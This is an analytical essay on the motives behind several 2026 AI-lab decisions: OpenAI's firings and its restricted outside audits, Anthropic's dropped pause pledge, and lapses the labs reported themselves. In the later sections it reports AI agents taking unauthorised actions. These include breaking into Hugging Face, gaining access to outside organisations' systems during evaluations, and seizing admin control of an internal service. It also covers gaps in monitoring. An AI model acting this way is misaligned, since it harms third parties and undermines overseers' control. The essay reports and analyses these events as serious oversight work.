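An account of someone's motive can sometimes be tested by the predictions that follow from it, provided they are made before the outcome and differ from those that follow from competing accounts. The three researchers made such predictions. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR, and the letter urged the company not to treat the firings as a "pretext for stepping away" from its partnerships with outside auditors.

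OpenAI also said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. On 16 November it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as four of them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The feared break with METR has not happened.

Whether OpenAI cut outside oversight depends on the starting point. Compared with the summer, it expanded it. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site in total, whereas Apollo's team will have four months. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral critic, but the terms it describes are mostly public.)

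Compared with the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised outside evaluators on 12 September, OpenAI cut it sharply.

- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says outright that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It has six weeks from early December, OpenAI decides on any request for more access, and it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
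- METR will examine misbehaviour in a single large training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, which thezvi quotes, that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.
- Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its staff, they must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), another NPR story.

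Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI answered that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's announcement linked the assessments to the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. The announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, according to thezvi.

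So the weaker prediction came true, and it matters how much that says about the firings. Suppose that OpenAI fired the three partly to reduce outside scrutiny. It might still have kept METR on with probability 0.6, given how many people were watching, and it would have offered less than Altman had promised with probability 0.9. Suppose instead that it fired them for breaking rules on information. Then it would have kept METR with probability 0.9, but it might well have offered less than promised anyway, say with probability 0.7, because it worried about its secrets. Together the two outcomes give

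$$\frac{0.6}{0.9} \times \frac{0.9}{0.7} \approx 0.86$$

which moves even odds to about 46% for the researchers' explanation. The test hardly moves the reader at all, and the invented figures could easily tip it the other way. The letter may also have spoiled its own test. If OpenAI had been tempted to drop METR, a public warning that it was about to do so would have been a good reason not to.

After the November announcement, Balesni explained part of the basis for his prediction. In the week he left, he wrote, he had watched outside auditors haggle with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's pledge. If so, he was extrapolating from something he had seen, which makes him a better witness to the negotiations. But it also means that the narrowing had begun before the firings and would probably have continued without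 them. Korbak's reaction in November is further evidence against a plan. He called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly, and a chief executive can overpromise on social media without intending to punish anybody.

### Redaction and the rules for talking

METR's account of redaction is one of the few parts of the story that comes from neither OpenAI nor the people it fired. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine its monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story of 22 October, reports that OpenAI received the full 61 pages of findings and that the two groups agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. They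 said that some of their earlier evaluations had allowed such disclosure, and that they expected more openness in future.

The exercise ended seven weeks before the firings, so these terms support the researchers' fears less than they would if OpenAI had imposed them afterward. The later agreements are somewhat more open, and OpenAI relaxed its control over redactions between August and November. Transluce may say publicly if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, will report which of its requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that oversees safety. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency".

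The agreement set a stricter rule for conversations with staff. An Apollo evaluator and an unapproved OpenAI researcher would now break it if they started discussing their work on Signal. Korbak had asked for clear rules about how staff may talk to auditors, and the agreement in a sense provided them. If OpenAI needed the new November protocols to settle who may talk to whom, its old policies were perhaps less clear on that point than its 9 October reply implied, though they may have been clear about secrets and unapproved apps.

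The researchers also predicted the firings would frighten their colleagues. Korbak says people still at OpenAI have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He is likely to hear mainly from the frightened ones, and nobody else can check what they told him. But the fear could be real even if OpenAI had good reason to fire all three.

### A firing and a change of policy

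Proof of retaliation would show that some of OpenAI's leaders were willing to punish criticism, which would give readers good reason to trust the company's explanations of other decisions less. It would not show why OpenAI changed any particular safety rule. No safety framework changed on 1 October, and the people who handle a leak investigation may not be the people who draft or approve the Preparedness Framework. If an internal file instead cleared OpenAI completely, the three researchers would still be well placed to describe what they saw of its safety work.

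The dispute does bear on two policy questions. One is whether OpenAI will keep its models' reasoning readable. In its reply, OpenAI agreed with the letter that this "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". This is a version of the argument about pressure from rivals, and because both sides accept it, it can't help decide between their accounts. OpenAI could have made it out of a sincere fear of a race towards unreadable models, or to keep its options open until every other company had signed.

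The other question is how much outside evaluators may see. The evidence about motive is unusually good here because OpenAI supplied some of it. The company told the Journal that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, had wanted to make sure that outside groups could not view its intellectual property during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak says he argued internally that METR would get too little access. Both sides therefore agree that access and secrecy were in conflict.

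That reason is at least partly commercial, since the designs are worth a great deal to competitors. It could also be about safety, because a developer may want to keep powerful designs away from rivals it fears are careless. Anthropic withholds its model designs from METR too. Whether OpenAI also withholds things that no competitor could use, such as embarrassing records of its own agents' behaviour, would distinguish the two motives. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", a category that could cover almost anything.

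## How Anthropic's decision-makers explain the dropped pause pledge

In RSP 3.0, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell short. Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year and led the drafting, published a very long explanation of his reasons the day the policy came out. Anthropic was far more forthcoming than OpenAI, which would not describe the breach of trust behind its three dismissals.

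People who take part in a decision know the reasons for it best, but they usually also have the strongest interest in giving a flattering account. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, so his reputation depends partly on how people judge them. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. One commenter on his post was astonished that people could debate the change at such length without mentioning how rich he would become when the company listed its shares. His account may still be true, but these interests make it wise to rely most on the parts other people can check and on admissions that go against his interests.

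### Karnofsky's case against the old rule

Karnofsky wrote that the change was "first and foremost" about learning from design flaws. Anthropic had set its safeguards by asking what it would take to keep the risk from a model low and writing down the answer, whether or not anyone knew how to achieve it in time.

Karnofsky thinks the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) worked fairly well for the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards, which Anthropic activated in May 2025. One aim of these safeguards was to stop people from tricking Claude into helping with chemical or biological weapons. They required work from many departments that had other priorities, and he believes the company would not have managed it without something like the RSP.

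The next level was much harder to meet, because staff generally understood it to require protecting the model from theft by government-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that Claude would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have such protection in place by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

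He says that the rule had begun to distort the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed the threshold, it would have to slow down or stop, which "could be extremely damaging to the company". He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on schedule. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

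This admission is the best evidence in his post. It doesn't flatter his employer, and in it he describes what he felt while doing the work, which people know better than the causes of their decisions. He led the rewrite, so anyone who doubted Anthropic's risk assessments before February 2026 can now cite him.

Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would achieve anything. He had once imagined a clear line between safe and dangerous models. But Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, and nine months later, despite running a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this situation the "grey zone" and expects companies to be in it for a long time. He thought if Anthropic paused alone during that time, it would look alarmist, and some competitors would see an opportunity.

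### Learning or rival pressure

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* quotes these remarks, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes more of the interview in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Kaplan denied that the company was making a U-turn. He said that if all its competitors were openly doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, Anthropic would do as well or better.

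| Reason | Who gave it | Explanation it fits | What could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next safeguards were out of reach in the time available | Karnofsky | Learning | Anthropic's security plans from 2025 |
| The pledge put pressure on staff to rate models as safe | Karnofsky | Learning | Successive drafts of the risk assessments |
| If Anthropic paused alone, careless developers would set the pace | Kaplan, Karnofsky, the company's announcement | Rival pressure | What leaders said about each competitor's safeguards |
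| Governments have done little about AI safety | The company's announcement | Rival pressure, since nobody else can restrain competitors | Whether leaders expected more in 2023 |

The insiders disagree about whether the lack of regulation prompted the change. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* quotes the announcement's claim that policy had moved towards "prioritising AI competitiveness and economic growth". Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how promising the environment for policy and coordination would be. But Karnofsky wrote that the lack of regulation had not prompted the change, because it was not new. He may be giving his own reason, while his colleagues give theirs or one they thought the public would accept.

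Anthropic may have dropped the pledge because it learned that the old rule did not work. This explanation passes the hoop test, meaning that it is not ruled out, because people who applied the rule had run into trouble with it. Oliver Habryka, a severe critic of the company who runs an online forum that many AI safety researchers use, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He has no reason to help the company, so his agreement carries some weight.

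The main problem with the pledge was that it would soon have forced Anthropic to pause. That was its purpose, so this doesn't necessarily mean the pledge was wrong. Karnofsky also needs the premise that pausing would do little good, and he supports it by pointing to rivals. He wrote that slowing down might be a good idea if other developers could be trusted to do the same, but he did not find that plausible.

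By his own account, he might have decided differently about the pause if competitors had been more careful. He would probably have wanted the other parts of RSP 3.0, such as achievable goals and franker risk reports, whatever competitors were doing. Learning explains those parts well, but pressure from competitors is a better explanation for dropping the pledge.

Karnofsky would probably object that the parts can't be separated. He argued that staff could not follow two plans at once, one listing achievable goals and the other listing whatever would make the risk very low. Anthropic might instead have relieved the pressure on its staff by letting an outside body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. But Karnofsky describes outside review as experimental and says it was hard to find reviewers without conflicts of interest, partly because Anthropic's employees are potential donors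 to the nonprofits that might do the reviews.

Futurism recounts Dario Amodei's story that he had already held back a powerful model in the summer of 2022 because he was worried about its risks, and that OpenAI released ChatGPT months later and took the headlines. Anthropic's leaders could have learned from this that one company's restraint does not slow the others. They could also have learned the commercial lesson that restraint is expensive.

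### Whether the pledge ever bound the company

Karnofsky defends the change by saying that Anthropic always had the right to revise the RSP, and that the policy also had an escape clause for when other developers were less careful. Under the wording Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic "might lower" its safeguards in that case, but would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

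Outsiders remember a firmer promise. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was a binding commitment. When someone complained online in 2023 that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic couldn't have read it. He now says he meant only that the policy specified the conditions, not that they would never change.

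Both sides can be right about the facts, because the text included the right to revise and staff also talked as if the company would not use it to escape a pause. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, conceded that many employees had given a much more "ironclad" impression in 2023 and 2024 than he now thinks made sense. He called this poor judgement, including on his own part. His concession is more useful than Habryka's memory alone, because Thomas gains nothing by agreeing with a critic of his employer.

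Thomas and Habryka also say that Karnofsky had been consistent in what he said about the RSP. Another commenter disagreed, citing a report in which Karnofsky had described companies promising to delay AI development if needed. Karnofsky answered that his past writing on such promises generally discussed escape clauses too, and the report does suggest one for cases where other developers do not hold back. He therefore probably did not invent his view of unilateral pauses in 2026 to suit the company. But he did not work at Anthropic when it made the pledge, so his consistency is weak evidence of what its founders intended.

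If Anthropic's leaders meant the pledge seriously in 2023, they later changed their minds, possibly because of what they had learned, pressure from rivals, or money. If they never meant to keep it if doing so became expensive, the question is why they let their own staff say they would. Habryka's answer is that this impression made it respectable to work at Anthropic. Thomas agreed that the RSP had played some role in recruitment.

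He would not comment on whether it had also helped to raise money from investors who cared about safety. His silence is not much evidence either way, since employees seldom discuss fundraising in public. Commercial pressure can favour strict rules as well as loose ones, because a company that markets itself as more careful than its rivals risks losing staff and customers when it drops a pledge.

### The critics and the sympathisers

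Most critics do not say that Anthropic should have paused just because it had promised to. Mowshowitz thinks the company broke an important promise, and that this will make future agreements between AI companies and governments harder. He also thanked Anthropic for admitting it in advance instead of waiting until the rule got in the way of a launch. He thinks Anthropic was already relying mostly on its own judgement when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6. If so, the new text described what the company was already doing.

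Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, said that as far as he could recall, AI companies that promise an expensive precaution always go back on it when the time comes to carry it out, with one partial exception. His prediction about how companies behave does not depend on whether their reasons are sincere.

Williams and Freund of GovAI came to accept the change, with reservations. The researcher who posts as davidad went further, arguing that voluntary slowdowns were reasonable in 2024, when they might have led to an agreement between many developers, but that by 2026 racing was the right choice, "not just for profit".

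Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* quotes Chris Painter of METR as saying that Anthropic was moving its safety plans into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. This explanation is close to Karnofsky's grey zone, but it makes the change sound much more alarming. Painter called the change evidence that society is not prepared for catastrophic risks from AI, and worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

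A commenter writing as I.M.J. McInnis raised the objection that best tests the explanation based on pressure from rivals. McInnis argued that if Anthropic dropped its pledge only because others would not stop, it should have been campaigning loudly for everyone to stop. McInnis complained that Amodei instead tends to open his essays by dismissing the possibility of a pause.

Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and donated $20 million to a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026). In September 2026 Amodei called for governments and companies to control the pace of AI together. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first,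 the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that it can be safe. Only the first is about rivals. If he also opposes a pause for the other two reasons, better-behaved competitors might not have been enough to make him keep the pledge.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic published RSP 3.0 in the same week that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei an ultimatum to loosen the company's limits on military use of Claude or risk losing a $200 million contract. Futurism wrote that the timing "can't be overlooked", and Engadget's headline put the change "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign". Duffy and Eadicicco wrote that a connection was not clear. None of these reports quotes an insider linking the two.

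The dates count against the idea that the ultimatum caused the change. Karnofsky says he began pushing for it in February 2025. Thomas says staff could see early discussion of something similar in January 2025, and that drafts close to the final text had been widely visible for at least three months. Both accounts come from colleagues, but dated files could confirm them. One such date is already public. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set one of the new policy's accompanying goals on 19 February, five days before it published the policy.

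Hegseth's ultimatum was about Anthropic's restrictions on weapons and surveillance, and RSP 3.0 did not loosen either of them. If Anthropic had been trying to appease the Pentagon, it would have made a concession on those restrictions instead.

The Pentagon could still have influenced the timing. Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that the board approved the changes only "very recently", so the directors may have voted during the dispute. No director has said publicly what the board discussed.

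Mrinank Sharma resigned two weeks before the announcement. City AM says the policy change reportedly contributed to his departure, but does not say who reported this. Thomas's dates for the early drafts make that more plausible, because Sharma could have read a draft before he resigned.

### When an admission about competition counts

Several outlets presented the change as a commercial one. Duffy and Eadicicco wrote that Anthropic had said its old policy could hinder its ability to compete in a growing market. But the passages they quote from the announcement are about a world that is "less safe" if careful developers pause while others continue, and none mentions Anthropic's revenue or customers. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executive of Google DeepMind had recently expressed a similar view about slowing down alone.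 He shares Anthropic's interest in continuing, so his view is evidence only that the argument was common among AI leaders.

The AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, published by the Center for AI Safety, described companies weakening their commitments "as profit incentives grow". This explanation may be right, but it infers the companies' motives from their incentives.

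An executive who admits that competition mattered has not admitted to acting for money. As an invented example, suppose that an executive worried about careless rivals would mention competitors with probability 0.8. One who wanted revenue would do so with probability 0.5, since rivals are more respectable to mention than customers, and one who had simply found the old rule unworkable would do so with probability 0.3. If the three explanations start out equally likely, Kaplan's remark raises the probability that he was worried about rivals from 33% to 50%. It slightly lowers the probability that he wanted revenue, to 31%, and lowers the probability that he found the rule unworkable to 19%.

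An admission would count as evidence of commercial pressure if it named a loss that even careful competitors could cause, such as the loss of customers, investors or staff. Kaplan came close when he said that a company that stopped would most likely "lose relevance as an innovator". He may have meant that Anthropic would no longer influence how others build AI, or that its products would fall behind.

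Karnofsky was more direct about business costs. He wrote that safety policies should seek the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", though he added that he did not value business goals for their own sake. He argued that burdensome rules with small benefits lead staff to follow them only on paper and create hostility to safety in general. He thus acknowledged that the burden on the business influenced the policy's design. Whether this shows commercial pressure depends on whether he would have accepted a very large burden for a very large benefit. Dropping the pledge doesn't settle that, because he thought a lone pause would have little benefit.

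Amodei's view of Anthropic's purpose makes the two kinds of pressure even harder to separate. He calls it the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He says this works better if Anthropic is the leading company, although he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. On this view, a larger market share is good for safety, so Anthropic can defend almost any commercially useful decision on safety grounds, and people who sincerely believe in the strategy would say much the same things as people who use it as an excuse.

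Decisions that cost Anthropic money are better evidence of its motives than its explanations are. In October, Amodei answered Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed RSP 3.0 among the company's failings. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed safety decisions that had cost the company money, including strict filters on biological questions and a delay to its Mythos model. thezvi accepted that the decisions were costly, but thought that in several cases other considerations had left Anthropic little choice, in ways the public could not easily see. Internal forecasts of the lost revenue would help in judging this, as would a record of who proposed each decision and whether anyone outside the company was demanding it.

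### Growth, the stock market listing and a new pause

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, nine months after the company dropped the pledge. Shortly afterwards, Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Her sources were three former employees and two people familiar with the company. Anthropic's growth to more than 5,000 employees is plain to see, but the claim about its culture is a judgement. The sources may know the culture well from their own teams, but readers can't tell whether any of them saw the work on the RSP.

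Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, who said that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Adler was reporting what other researchers tell him, not speaking as a former Anthropic employee, and he co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, joined the protest outside its headquarters on the day of the listing.

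A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision and wanted safety to be "something on which AI companies compete". The reply covers the company's aims, not the conditions inside it that the sources described.

In the same article, Nolan reports that several former employees said Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Some added that personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei had played a part. Accounts of the company's founding usually mention only the safety concerns.

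The report on Anthropic's culture matters more under RSP 3.0 than it would have under the old policy. Karnofsky wrote that such policies work mainly through employees who take them seriously. He expects Anthropic to meet its new goals because missing them would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews. If fewer people at Anthropic now care about safety, those incentives are weaker, and the company no longer has the pause pledge as a backstop.

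There is some evidence so far for Karnofsky's claim that ambitious but achievable goals get results. In February Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find such weaknesses. It was moderately confident of succeeding by 1 January 2027, and it reported that it had finished on 6 October 2026. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged its own success, and one early result can't show how the company would behave if a goal conflicted with a launch.

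By 30 November Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei presented the company's new measures as voluntary and unilateral. This does not quite contradict what Kaplan said in February, because he objected to promising a pause in advance. Karnofsky had also written that a lone pause might be right in some circumstances.

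Anthropic's voluntary delay is only weak evidence that commercial pressure didn't drive its decisions, because the company had less to lose by waiting. It announced the delay 11 days after its listing, when it had already sold its shares, and OpenAI was also holding back a model. Leaders worried about careless rivals and leaders worried about losing customers would both be more willing to slow down in that situation.

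In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that significantly hurt the company. In December, he wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes does not, and at other times events leave it no choice.

Karnofsky may have the best evidence. In February he wrote that he had a private document describing the circumstances in which he thought a unilateral pause would be right, and that he might adapt it for publication. Anthropic could release the original with its date. If the circumstances it describes resemble those of November, that would support his claim that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but remained willing to do so.

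## What companies' own reports of lapses show about motive

Karnofsky's remark that he had felt enormous pressure to rate models as safe is an admission against interest, a statement that damages the speaker or the organisation they speak for. Courts often treat such statements as more reliable than others. Companies also make them when they report lapses in their own safety work, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done since 2024. These reports usually include an explanation, which is much less credible than the admission that the lapse occurred.

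### Why the reason needs its own evidence

OpenAI admitted that its monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Suppose a company would say this with probability 0.5 if it were true and 0.005 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.005 = 100, enough to persuade most sceptics. Pachocki's explanation was that OpenAI had underestimated the model. A company that really had done so might say it with probability 0.6, and one that had left the monitoring off to save computing power might say it with probability 0.5. That ratio is only 1.2. (These probabilities are invented, like the earlier ones.)

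A company's admission of a lapse is better evidence that the lapse happened than of why it happened. Admitting a lapse is more damaging than saying nothing, but once a company has admitted one, "we made a mistake" is usually the least damaging explanation, far less so than "we knew, and we went ahead to save a month". A stated reason becomes more believable only when it is itself embarrassing.

On 26 August 2026 OpenAI published two documents about the break-in that differ in how much fault they admit. In its technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have" in the equivalent sentence, which concedes a fault. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI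 attack on Hugging Face* (2026) both quoted the milder version. Lawyers may have influenced the wording of the technical report, since Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena that week.

Timing also affects how much an admission harms a company. OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the break-in, because Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion five days earlier. Anthropic had more choice about disclosing its own incidents, since the organisations it managed to reach had not noticed them. But it began looking for them only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the second company to admit a lapse attracts less attention than the first.

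### Three days late

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) includes the company's first review of whether it had followed the policy. Anthropic had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how and where to record changes to its placeholder evaluations, the provisional tests named in the policy. In some other tests, staff might have got slightly better performance out of the model with standard techniques, such as having it reason step by step.

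Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk because it had used the three days to improve the tests, the replacement tests were more accurate than the placeholders, and its models were still far enough from the danger thresholds. The company was assessing its own conduct, but the lapses do look minor.

Little here suggests commercial pressure. Finishing a test late speeds up a launch only if the launch goes ahead without it, and Anthropic did not say which model it was testing. An unworkable rule would explain the missed deadline. According to the policy's October 2024 changelog, testing every three months had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and the new version allowed six months. Too few staff would also explain it, and in the same announcement Anthropic advertised a job coordinating the many teams that had to carry out the policy. Carelessness is a better explanation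 for the weak tests, because the missing techniques were standard and the rule allowed them.

Anthropic concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it should track compliance better. More flexibility is a reasonable response to a missed deadline, but a strange one to tests that might have understated what a model could do. That problem would call for stricter testing.

### Filters that were off for eleven months

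Anthropic's later risk reports have contained more serious lapses. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed that filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Most coverage led on the report's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that the filter lapse was the most serious item.

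According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, a technical setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of alerts for about 50,000 contractors. Many worked for firms whose vetting would not have stopped even an unsophisticated malicious applicant. Anthropic later had one of its models check all 133 million exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197. Most of those came from Anthropic's own staff or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Reviewers read the remaining 62 and found no clearly malicious use, though a handful of conversations could have served good or bad purposes.

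Anthropic raised its rating of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible", and said that other undiscovered problems of this kind were now more likely. Both statements go against its interest. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi credited the company with revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

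Outsiders have had little chance to test that presumption. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by reviewers at METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could judge the argument but could not search the company's files for anything left out. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though they say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic did let a copy of its own model, Claude Mythos 5, read much of its internal Slack, but that is a poor substitute for giving an independent reviewer the same access. The model found no claim in the misalignment section that it thought the writers knew to be false, but it called one passage more reassuring than the facts supported.

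Carelessness is the most likely explanation for the missing filters. Anthropic ran the filters elsewhere, so the rule was workable, and a staff shortage would explain slow checking better than eleven months without any alerts. Commercial pressure would be a plausible explanation if someone had deliberately applied the setting because the filters kept interrupting contractors' work. The record of who applied it, and what they wrote at the time, would probably settle the question.

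In February 2026, Karnofsky cited the ASL-3 safeguards as a case where the RSP had worked fairly well. By then the filters had been off on those platforms for nine months, but Anthropic discovered this only after its February risk report. He could have been sincere and still wrong about how well the safeguards had worked.

Companies do not report every lapse that outsiders allege. Smith, on the news site gentic.news, summarises a LessWrong post arguing that Anthropic probably broke RSP 3.0 when it released Claude Mythos Preview to outside partners. The policy requires a published discussion of how a much more capable model changes the risk analysis, and the post says that there was none. But the rule applies when Anthropic "publicly" deploys a model, so the answer may depend on whether a release to selected partners counts. (The site labels the summary as AI-generated, and it relies on that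 single post.)

### An explanation that changed in a month

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside evaluation partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the problem in six.

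In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and listed several ways they compared favourably with OpenAI's. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company also blamed two alignment problems. The models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

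Between Anthropic's first explanation and its revised one, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet in a test that deliberately gave it access, so a misunderstanding about internet access could not explain them. Anthropic may have changed its explanation because of the British report or because its own investigation had progressed. Either way, a company's first explanation of a lapse deserves less weight than one that has had to account for an outsider's evidence.

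The August post also comes closer to showing motive, because Anthropic wrote that by the spring of 2026 it was producing training environments, the tasks on which a model practises, faster than its systems could vet them. Human reviewers had dismissed some valid warnings as false alarms. Some training runs had also accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning, which the company tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its thinking. In April Anthropic froze changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

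The backlog could have arisen because leaders who wanted the next model sooner chose to produce those environments quickly, or because the company had too few reviewers. These causes are hard to separate because a company chooses how many people to assign to checking. Anthropic was able to reassign people that spring, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. By the end of June it had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If it lacked reviewers, the cause was probably a shortage of suitable people or the low priority of the work, not a lack of money.

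By Anthropic's account, the freeze and the reassignments came months before the July disclosures, which counts against the idea that the company acts only when embarrassed. The effort still missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, where Anthropic generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In July it explained that a test containing only fictional targets can seem low-risk. If that is right, the company simply failed to foresee the problem. A record showing that an employee had asked for closer monitoring of evaluations would be good evidence against this explanation.

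### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's technical report gives dates that help test its stated reason. In late May an internal team saw an AI agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and took the service offline. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. The main break-in at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July.

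OpenAI could easily have underestimated its models in May. By 7 July it had evidence of what they could do, so that explanation is harder to accept. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or see how significant it was. If so, the people who decided to resume may not have been the ones who had seen the warnings. A record of who approved the restart, and what they had read, would show whether they misjudged the danger or accepted it.

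The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so pressure to meet a launch date is an unlikely explanation. A wish to save computing power is more plausible. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing needed for its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. Before the break-in, the company had focused its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. That choice is consistent with trying to save computing power, but also with a sincere belief that its evaluations were contained. Understaffing might explain the on-call decision in June, but OpenAI has not said how many people were on duty.

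The break-in may not have breached OpenAI's published policy, and an unworkable rule does not seem to be the problem. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and OpenAI has not said that the prototype had reached that level.

The reports explain the agents' behaviour much better than the staff's. OpenAI limited its own report to technical lessons and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. According to Forlini, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the sighting in May, the decision in June and the discovery on 5 July, the events most likely to show why people let the evaluations continue.

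### What happened to the rules

| Lapse | Change afterwards | Internal record that would help explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's late test (2024) | Relaxed: six months between tests instead of three, with better tracking | Complaints about the three-month interval from before the missed deadline |
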